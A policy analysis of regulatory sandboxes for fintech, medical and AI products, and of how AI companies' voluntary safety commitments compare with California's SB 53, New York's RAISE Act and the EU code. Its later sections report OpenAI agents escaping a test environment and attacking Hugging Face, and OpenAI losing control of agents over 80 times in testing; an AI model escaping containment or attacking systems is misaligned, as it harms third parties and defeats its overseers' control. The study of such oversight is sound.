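The exit stage of a sandbox matters most for whether a trial becomes a general rule. In Kenya, a firm that leaves the capital markets regulator's sandbox gets a licence if existing rules fit its product. If they don't, the regulator can let the firm operate temporarily until new rules are ready, while rivals that were not in the sandbox may have to wait for those rules.

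### Whether the firms did better

Cornelli and colleagues studied 56 start-ups that entered the FCA's sandbox in five groups between 2016 and 2019. The FCA chose firms it thought promising, so comparing them with ordinary start-ups would be misleading. The researchers instead compared firms already in the sandbox with firms admitted later. Both sets of firms had similar fundraising trends before entry.

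Firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox. Cornelli and colleagues put this at about $700,000 by applying the percentage to an average deal of $4.7 million, but the dollar figure is rough because firms raised money in only about 6% of quarters. The chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by about half, or 3.1 percentage points. When the researchers matched 54 of the firms with 158 similar ones that never entered, the increase in capital raised was again about 15%. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), also reports higher survival rates and more patenting.

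Most of the gain in funding came in the first two quarters after a firm entered the sandbox, and it faded after about two years. A test lasts six months, so investors were mostly responding to the FCA's decision to admit the firm, before the final results were available. Cornelli and colleagues also think investors found the firms easier to assess and that the case officers' advice lowered legal costs. Young firms gained more than older ones, and firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less.

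Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same scheme but concluded that the FCA mainly picked better firms. They matched each sandbox firm with a start-up founded in the same industry and year. The sandbox firms had more employees and were more likely to raise money, but they did no better after entry than before.

The two studies disagree partly for statistical reasons. Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of entry vary with a firm's age, location and the sex of its chief executive, but Hellmann and colleagues did not. Hellmann and colleagues also had only 38 sandbox firms in their fundraising sample, and their estimate of the change after entry is compatible with a fall of about 8 percentage points or a rise of about 6. That range includes the 3.1-point rise that Cornelli and colleagues found. It excludes a 50%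 increase, which would be about 7.5 points because firms in this sample raised money in about 15% of quarters.

Hellmann and colleagues also looked at firms outside the sandbox. After a firm entered, more start-ups appeared in its industry in the second and third quarters, and more of them raised money in the fourth. They suggest that rivals copy what the regulator has already accepted. For example, the first regulated equity crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, so later platforms could expect to use the same method. An early approval would then harden into a precedent that helps followers. But the evidence is thin. The researchers tested two outcomes at nine time points each, and about two of the 18 results would look significant at the loosest threshold by chance. They found three, all after entry,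 as their explanation predicts.

Both newcomers and established firms have used the sandbox. *The Evolution of the FCA Sandbox* (McKee and Troullinou, 2022) reports that Barclays, NatWest and the London Stock Exchange Group have tested products in it.

### Whether the rules changed

About half of the regulators in the World Bank's 2020 report said live tests had led them to change regulations. Another 36% said they had given firms full authorisation, and 7% said a firm had to change its business model.

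The figures come from a survey that the World Bank ran in early 2019 with CGAP, a partnership that promotes access to finance. CGAP and World Bank's summary, *Regulatory Sandbox Global Survey* (2019), reports that 31 of the 62 regulators approached responded. The three percentages match seven, five and one out of 14, so the headline figure is probably based on seven regulators. When asked more broadly whether any of their innovation schemes, including advice units and start-up accelerators, had led to regulatory change, 11 regulators said yes and 13 said no.

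These regulators were judging their own programmes, and the country-level answers are confidential, so nobody else can check whether a "change" was a new law or a small clarification. CGAP itself reported little quantitative evidence that sandboxes drive substantial regulatory change in *Running a Sandbox May Cost Over $1M, Survey Shows*. Some policymakers also told the World Bank that the benefit came from talking openly with firms, which a regulator can do more cheaply without a sandbox. In Singapore, 75% of sandbox applicants withdrew or went ahead without needing a sandbox.

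The World Bank's individual cases are more informative than its percentages. In Dubai, the financial regulator worked with Sarwa, an online investment adviser, to understand its business. It then wrote the rules for that kind of product, and Sarwa moved from a restricted licence to a full one. One firm's trial clearly shaped a general rule, which may therefore fit that firm better than its rivals.

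Thailand's central bank reduced that risk by testing several providers at once. In 2017 it admitted eight financial institutions to its sandbox to test standardised QR codes for payments, and it approved five of them to offer the service. The trial helped the central bank and the industry agree on common standards. By the end of 2019, more than 3.7 million merchants accepted these payments, compared with 140,000 that took cards. The sandbox can't account for all of this uptake, because the payment system behind the codes already existed.

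### The FDA's precertification pilot

The FDA's trial of a new way to regulate medical software could not become a rule. The agency chose nine companies for the trial in 2017, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA drops PreCert report, new digital health guidances* (2022). The FDA would certify each company and its internal processes instead of examining each product in full. The idea suited software that changes often, since a full review of every version would be slow.

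FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* describes the programme's four parts. The FDA would appraise a company's organisational excellence, then decide whether a given product needed review before sale. If it did, the review would be shorter than usual. Data from actual use would then show whether the product remained safe and effective.

The FDA closed its Software Pre-Cert pilot in September 2022. Its final report concluded that fast-changing medical software could benefit from a new regulatory framework, but that creating one would require an act of Congress, according to Nelson Mullins' *FDA Concludes Software Pre-Cert Pilot Program, Noting Federal Legislative Action is Needed*. The agency acknowledged that it lacked the authority to build the programme as planned. At least one expert had told it so early on, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings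 of Pre-Cert pilot in report*.

The FAA could turn its drone exemptions into Part 107 because Congress had already given it the power to write such a rule. The FDA had no equivalent power, and good results from the nine companies in its pilot would not have given it one. The pilot's end therefore does not show that certifying companies is unsafe or unworkable. A regulator planning a trial can avoid this problem by checking at the start whether it could lawfully apply the result to everyone.

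### The UK's AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock. To join, an applicant must show that its device is novel, could benefit patients and raises a regulatory challenge that is ready for testing. When it announced the first participants, the MHRA said that selection does not count as regulatory approval.

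The MHRA chose four of 36 applicants for the AI Airlock pilot and seven of 51 for the second phase, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026). The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) covers four case studies and an independent evaluation, and recommends changes to the rules and to the support for developers. The second phase, on three regulatory challenges, finished in spring 2026 and produced a similar report.

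The MHRA states that neither report is formal guidance, so no developer has to follow the recommendations. But it expected the pilot to influence its future guidance on AI devices and its work with Approved Bodies, the organisations that assess devices before sale. If those bodies started asking every applicant for the kind of evidence the Airlock recommends, the recommendations would bind other firms in practice, even without a new regulation.

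In November 2026 the MHRA opened another Airlock, for AI in mental health. Repeated trials can delay a general rule, as they may have done for drones. It is too early to say that the MHRA is delaying one, because it published its first report only in October 2025. A fair test would be to check which of that report's recommendations the MHRA has put into guidance or law.

### Utah's agreements with single firms

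Utah makes agreements with one company at a time. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy opened in July 2024 and runs the Learning Laboratory programme, according to Government Technology. The office can offer participants a regulatory mitigation agreement, which may include lower fines, time to correct a breach before the state acts, and terms for compensating users. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, the first agreements went to ElizaChat, for a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and to Dentacor, for help in diagnosing dental conditions.

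The most contested agreement is with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions. It covers renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs that a licensed professional has already prescribed. According to its text, the agreement is between the AI office, the company and the state's professional licensing division, and lasts 12 months. Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. This figure measures agreement with doctors, not patient outcomes or how serious the other 1% of cases were.

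On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only after the state made it. The state defended its approach the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Two weeks later, the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should depend on access to a patient's health records from an ordinary doctor, comparing the benefits of that access with the information prescribers usually have when they renew a prescription.

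The dispute shows a weakness of agreements with one firm. Joby's rivals could comment on the draft criteria for its air taxi, but Utah's medical board raised its objections more than three months after the agreement began. However, the state could still change one company's terms much more easily than it could amend a law.

Utah's AI office also contributed to a law that binds other companies. Mental health was the first subject of its Learning Laboratory, and the office's work informed H.B. 452, which took effect in May 2025. The law requires chatbots that offer mental health support to disclose that they are not human, and it limits how suppliers can sell users' data and advertise through the chatbots. Suppliers that adopt a detailed safety policy and file it with the state gain a legal defence.

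The dates suggest that the law did not grow out of the ElizaChat agreement, although it followed within months. Legislators passed the law about eight months after the office opened, and the agreement was newer still, so the trial had hardly any time to produce results. The office's research and its discussions with experts and companies probably mattered more, and it could have done both without giving any company special terms. No similar law had followed from the Doctronic agreement by December 2026. If Utah later requires every automated renewal service to check health records, the May memo would be good evidence that the requirement came from the pilot.

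### Sandboxes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and Article 57 requires each member state to have at least one sandbox where developers can work out how to meet them. The requirements came before the trials, which can still affect guidance, technical standards and later amendments.

When a developer completes a test, the national authority gives it an exit report describing what the developer did and what the authority learned. The report isn't an approval, but the developer can use it as evidence in the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale. Assessors and market surveillance authorities must take the report "positively into account" and speed up the assessment to a reasonable extent. A developer that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good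 faith also avoids fines under the Act but remains liable for harm to others.

The exit report therefore gives participants a head start, while rivals may learn little from it. The European Commission can read the reports, but the public can see one only if both the developer and the authority agree. National authorities must also report each year on what they have learned, including any changes they recommend to the Act. These annual reports could show how often a sandbox test leads to a change in the rules.

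In August 2025 only Spain had a regulatory sandbox running, while five countries were setting one up, four had announced that they intended to, and 16 had reported no plans, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026), which takes the figures from the European Parliament's research service. Spain's sandbox had hosted 12 high-risk systems.

The Council of the EU gave final approval to amendments on 29 June 2026, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. They moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments also create an EU-level sandbox that gives small firms priority, and allow more real-world testing outside sandboxes, according to the industry group ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026). The Commission's original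 proposal had the EU's AI Office running the new sandbox from 2028, as CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

The new dates leave little time to learn from sandboxes, because requirements for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring apply from 2 December 2027, four months after the sandbox deadline. A developer that enters a new national sandbox on the day of the deadline and tests for six months would finish two months after the rules take effect. Its results could inform later amendments but would come too late to help it prepare.

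On 4 December 2026 member states agreed on a non-binding recommendation that sets common principles for sandboxes in all sectors, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, had described the Commission's draft as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. For that to work, national authorities would need to report which rules caused problems in their tests. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the AI Act as a space for perpetual experimentation and argues that this makes it a less stable regulatory environment.

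### What selection and missing counts allow evaluators to conclude

The table shows how selective the schemes are.

| Scheme | Applications | Admitted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA sandbox | Over 630 | Over 200 | About a third |
| Sandboxes in the 2019 survey | 522 | 200 | 38% |
| AI Airlock, pilot | 36 | 4 | 11% |
| AI Airlock, second phase | 51 | 7 | 14% |

The FCA figures come from the ScaleUp Institute's *FCA Regulatory Sandbox*, which also reports that 60% of firms that completed testing made "positive progress", including funding, partnerships, launches and industry recognition. The 60% figure excludes firms that did not finish and has no comparison group, so it shows very little about how the sandbox affected firms.

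Comparing admitted firms with rejected ones would not solve the problem by itself. In the 2019 survey, regulators rejected a quarter of unsuccessful applicants because they did not need the scheme, and 17% because they were not ready. Some rejected firms are therefore stronger than the participants, and others are weaker. When more applicants meet the criteria than there are places, it would be better to choose among them by lottery. A lottery could not reliably measure the effect on firms in a scheme with four or seven places, such as the Airlock, but it could over several years in a larger scheme.

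A regulator may also admit products that expose problems with a rule it already wanted to change, which makes it harder to tell whether the test led to the change. To show how often tests lead to rule changes, the regulator would need to publish which rule each test examined, what it expected to change, and what it did afterwards, including when it changed nothing. The Airlock comes closest to this because each product enters with a stated regulatory challenge.

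Neither a firm's funding nor the number of rules changed measures safety. The World Bank found no recorded consumer complaints against a sandbox firm in any country. This is encouraging, but as with drone flights under waiver, a clean record from a small trial cannot rule out rare failures. A regulator that bases a general rule on such a trial would still need to require every firm that later sells the product to report harm.

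## AI company safety commitments compared with the laws that followed

AI developers promised to manage the risks of their models before any government regulated those models. California and New York have since written parts of these promises into law, and the European Union has turned similar practices into a detailed code. Comparing the texts shows which clauses became binding and which were left out.

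### The promises and the laws

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, to test new models for dangerous abilities before release and to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

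Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels, each with its own required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause training if the safeguards for the next level were not ready. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which barred the release of any model whose risk stayed above "medium" after safeguards. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024.

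That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies each promised to publish such a framework, and others joined later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves.

The EU's AI Act put broad duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet these duties. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

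California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The state later amended the act, which applies from January 2027.

The table compares the main clauses. The SB 53 column follows the full text in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The RAISE column describes the amended version and draws partly on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

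| Clause | White House, 2023 | First company frameworks | Seoul, 2024 | EU Code, 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | None | Firm sets them | Firm sets them | Firm sets them and justifies them to the EU's AI Office | Firm sets and publishes them | Firm sets them |
| Testing | Before release | Repeated during training | Throughout a model's life | Full assessment before release | As the firm's framework provides, with a published summary | As the firm's framework provides |
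| Safeguards | Labels on AI-generated content | Fixed for each risk level | Firm explains its approach | Enough to make the risk acceptable | Firm must apply its own | Firm must apply its own |
| Security | Protect unreleased weights | Stricter at each level | Protect unreleased weights | Meet a stated security goal | Firm describes its protection of weights | Firm describes its protection |
| Incident reports | Share information, no deadline | No duty to tell government | Share information, no deadline | 2 to 15 days, by severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger |
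| Outside review | External testers | Varies | Where appropriate | Required, with exceptions | Disclose how far outsiders were involved | Disclose whether used |
| Duty to halt | None | Yes, at Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable | None | None |
| Penalties | None | None | None | Fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

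### What became binding and what disappeared

Publishing a safety framework is the voluntary commitment that most clearly became law. A few companies did it by choice in 2023, and California's SB 53 now requires it of every large developer that trains a model above a certain size. The law also made the promises to assess risks, apply safeguards and protect model weights binding. It went further than the pledges in one respect, by setting deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the government.

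The duty to halt disappeared from the American laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, RAISE as first passed would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but New York removed this ban from the final text. In Europe, a company that has signed the code still may not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable. The company assesses the risk itself but has to justify the result to the AI Office.

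Both state laws also lost their requirements for outside review. SB 53 gained an audit requirement in July 2025, but it was removed before the final vote. RAISE's requirement was removed too. In 2026, Illinois passed a law that makes outside review compulsory.

The frontier safety texts no longer cover labels for AI-generated content because lawmakers moved the subject into other laws, such as the AI Act's separate rules on transparency.

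California's legislature had also passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, to have safety measures in place before training began, and to pay for annual audits. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The Future of Privacy Forum describes SB 53 as a pared-down successor without these provisions.

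CSIS compared nine texts and found that the strictest state bills failed while those close to industry practice became law. This fits the possibility, raised by the survey experiments, that a pledge helps a law that copies it and hurts a stricter one. Lobbying could produce the same pattern without changing public opinion. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, San Francisco Public Press, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them.

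### What the drafters cited

In the findings that open SB 53, the legislature wrote that the major developers had already made company policies called frontier AI frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some were not reporting enough to protect the public. The legislature also relied on a report by experts whom Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The findings do not name the White House or Seoul commitments.

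*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the July 2025 announcement by the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, credits the same expert group. The official record therefore supports a link from company frameworks to the statute, partly through the experts.

Applying the five questions for tracing a rule to an approval gives a mixed result. SB 53 came later than the frameworks, shares their structure, cites them and binds companies that never published one. It is less certain that California would have passed a different law without them. SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, also required a written safety protocol, but Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs by then. No American bill from before the first framework offers a clear comparison.

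The influence of one text is also hard to separate from that of another, because the same people worked on several of them. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired the EU working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote the California experts' report and was vice-chair of the code's transparency group. CSIS concludes that the texts evolved together, with the same companies commenting on each.

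SB 53's influence on RAISE is easier to trace. As first passed, RAISE applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing, and it defined a disaster as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries. The final version and SB 53 both use thresholds of $500 million in annual revenue and 50 deaths or serious injuries. Two legislatures would be unlikely to choose the same two numbers independently. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" on later bills, but states can still depart from it, as Illinois did with its audit requirement.

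### How a self-written framework becomes law

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it protects weights and how it uses outside assessors. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

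The law specifies which subjects a developer must address but leaves the content almost entirely to the developer. A developer must define a threshold, for example, but no official can object that it is too high. The developer can face a penalty if it breaks its own rule or makes a materially false statement about following it. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

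A law that requires companies to keep their own safety commitments can penalise the more careful company. Suppose two companies find the same dangerous ability in similar models. The first has promised to delay release until it has a particular safeguard, and the second has promised to "consider appropriate measures". If both release immediately, only the first has broken the law. This gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

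In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied, Fortune reported, that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act on its own for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous, so the state would have had to prove what the company meant by it.

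Supporters of SB 53 see frameworks written by the companies themselves as a sensible first step. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), companies hold much of the relevant expertise, and strict rules written too early could entrench policies that don't work. The law instead collects evidence for later rules, and officials check what companies claim. This is close to the reasoning in *Chenery* for deciding cases before writing a general rule.

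Verification is the weaker part of California's SB 53. The law does not authorize any official to inspect companies or test models. Companies send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the law protects employees who report dangers. The Attorney General can sue, but would normally need to learn of a violation first.

California's law spreads only some safety knowledge between companies. Rivals can read the frameworks and the summaries published at release, except for anything redacted as a trade secret, but they can't read incident reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of incidents every year from January 2027.

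### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors did not. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular risk reports, some with outside review.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests had often failed to settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the policy had not produced the clear warnings that might have moved governments to act. Politics in the United States had turned against regulation. Anthropic thought that one company could not by itself achieve the strongest safeguards, such as security against attacks by foreign states. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping while competitors carried on would not help anyone.

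Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told the magazine that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, without any single moment causing alarm. He also saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models. A promise to stop is also easy to keep until a company would actually have to stop, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as its models became much more capable.

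Anthropic's argument about competitors is still reasonable. If one careful company pauses and the others do not, the public may face the same risks with a less careful company in the lead. But that argument applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The main change was that Anthropic no longer expected governments or rivals to follow.

The new policy does allow for some outside review. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of the risk that AI could automate AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and shared a draft of an internal review. METR also noted that the assessment relied substantially on nonpublic evidence. SB 53 does not require Anthropic to obtain METR's review or answer its questions.

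Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need permission, and no official judges whether the justification is good enough. A company therefore breaks the law if it violates a commitment in its current framework, but it is free to remove that commitment.

Anthropic's pause commitment may not have been in the legally binding document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The Attorney General could argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy also counts as a framework, because the law defines one by its content (documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk) rather than its title. Nobody appears to have tested that argument in court. If separate documents are acceptable, a company can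 keep its more ambitious promises out of the enforceable one.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

### The threshold of 10^26 operations

A computing threshold from a temporary order later became part of permanent law. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the basic calculations a computer performs in training. The figure was a stopgap until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished one.

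By then California had used the order's threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, together with a minimum training cost of $100 million. SB 53 kept the threshold but replaced the cost minimum with a revenue test, and RAISE ended up with the same combination. The order had no legal force when SB 53 and RAISE passed, but both laws use its placeholder threshold to determine which models they cover. The EU set its threshold at 10^25, a tenth of that amount, and lets its AI Office add smaller models that pose similar risks.

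The statute counts operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model receives rewards for good results. If a company uses 6 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 9 × 10^25 is below the threshold. If the company then updates the same model with another 2 × 10^25, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the updated version is covered. The count starts again if the company trains a new model from scratch. The statute does not mention the computing that an older model uses to write training data for a newer one.

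Coverage depends on the model as well as the company. A developer counts as large if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and its revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. But the requirements for a framework, release reports and incident reports apply only to models above the compute threshold. The rules protecting employees who report dangers also cover a frontier developer's smaller general-purpose models.

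That distinction became important on 4 December 2026, when *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an online post that quotes the article, many used "considerably less", and an Anthropic employee confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. California also counts reinforcement learning, so most of the year's Claude models appear to fall outside the main duties of SB 53. A commenter on the post noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still exceed the threshold.

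Outsiders had already disagreed about SB 53's coverage. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* put the law's threshold of 10^26 computing operations several orders of magnitude above current models, but also counted five to eight companies under the law. CSIS cited estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which as of May 2026 put three models above the threshold (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about 15 more between 10^25 and 10^26, where the EU's strictest duties apply. These estimates are hard to reconcile with Brookings' claim about the size of the gap. SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish how much computing they used, so outsiders have to estimate it.

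A fixed threshold also covers less as training methods improve. If developers needed a third as many operations each year for the same ability, matching a model that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 10^25 two years later. The most capable new models could still exceed the threshold if companies kept spending more, but Anthropic's figures show that a model can reach the frontier without exceeding it.

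California's law has a slow process for updating its definitions. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update them, but only the legislature can make the changes. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation, and legislators removed that power in response to objections.

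Kaplan's article concerned a possible replacement, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026. Companies would set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, which leaves out reinforcement learning, the training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Pachocki's proposal would bring back the duty to halt that legislators left out, but as another voluntary promise.

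### How companies score on their promises

Several groups have graded companies on their commitments using public documents, so a low score can mean that a company did little or that it disclosed little.

Wang, Huang and colleagues used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on the eight White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. SB 53 now requires large developers to describe how they protect weights, the commitment on which companies had disclosed least, though developers may redact details that could help an attacker.

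*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling and colleagues at the French nonprofit SaferAI, grades the frameworks that 12 companies published after Seoul. It uses 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored only 52%. Most frameworks gave no numerical limit on acceptable risk and did not specify which AI abilities would make the company pause development. These omissions seriously weaken a law that enforces whatever a company's framework contains.

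Other scorecards cited by CSIS show similar results. The Midas Project's tracker of the Seoul commitments gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading companies a C or worse. The 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks.

These graders mostly want stricter rules, and others might choose different criteria or weights. Their agreement is still informative because they used different rubrics. But the scores measure documents and disclosure more than safety. OpenAI scored highest on the White House commitments, but its agents attacked another company in July 2026.

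No published study appears to have compared companies' safety frameworks from before and after SB 53 took effect. Such a study could show whether companies made their promises more specific once the state could enforce them, or vaguer, as their incentives would suggest.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's first major lawsuit over a frontier developer's safety practices does not appear to rest on SB 53. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November. The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) names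 the same two grounds.

The attack fits poorly with SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. One part of the definition has no such minimum, but it applies only when a model uses deception to defeat its developer's controls, does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and materially raises catastrophic risk as a result. Lawyers could dispute whether breaking out of a hacking test qualifies. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener thought it a mistake that the law did not cover the attack.

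Other parts of SB 53 seem closer to the state's allegations. The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. SB 53 penalises a developer that breaks its published framework or makes false statements about following it. But a framework covers only catastrophic risks, and the state would have to show that OpenAI broke its framework, not just an internal policy.

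The older laws also offer some stronger remedies. SB 53 provides only for penalties, but under the older laws the state is seeking court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up related profits. The older laws' penalties are smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, compared with up to $1 million per violation under SB 53. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, compared with up to $80 million for 80 violations of SB 53. Courts can also count violations of the Unfair Competition Law in other ways, such as by the number of people misled, so the penalty could be much higher.

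The Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that break other laws, so the state could bring SB 53 into the case. Either way, an ordinary consumer law applied to the July attack more easily than SB 53, which was written for frontier AI. No incident appears to have led to a public penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026.

The case also tests how well officials can check companies' claims. The state served a subpoena in September and continued to monitor the wider industry's compliance with its laws, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted documents. If so, the subpoenas produced less than METR obtained from Anthropic by agreement.

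### Small firms and self-written rules

Defenders of SB 53 argue that its thresholds protect small companies, and the text supports them. In the findings, legislators state that they intend to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. As the bill advanced, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, so it covered fewer companies. A start-up that trains a model below 10^26 operations has no obligations under the main provisions.

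Critics reply that the largest companies wrote their own rules, and there is good evidence for this too. Brookings notes that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do, and that Anthropic endorsed it for being largely in line with the company's existing practices. Anthropic also published its own proposal for a transparency law in July 2025, while legislators were still debating the state bills. CSIS found that the proposal omitted security measures contained in Anthropic's own policy, so the company was proposing a law that required less than it had promised voluntarily.

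SB 53 can benefit large AI companies without doing much to protect them from competition. It does little to raise rivals' costs, because it exempts most smaller competitors and lets each large one write its own framework. A new entrant can even study the published frameworks before writing its own. Large companies benefit because the law requires little beyond their existing practice.

The law could still distort decisions near the thresholds. Brookings reports a concern that companies might train models just below 10^26 operations or arrange their business to stay under $500 million in revenue. The incentive is probably weak for now, because the largest penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue threshold and writing a framework costs far less than training a frontier model. Anthropic's smaller models are not evidence of avoidance, since using less computing saves money with or without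 the law.

Revenue is also a poor guide to risk. Safe Superintelligence, a lab founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. A company like that could train a model using more than 10^26 operations without having to write a framework, although it would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about a model at release.

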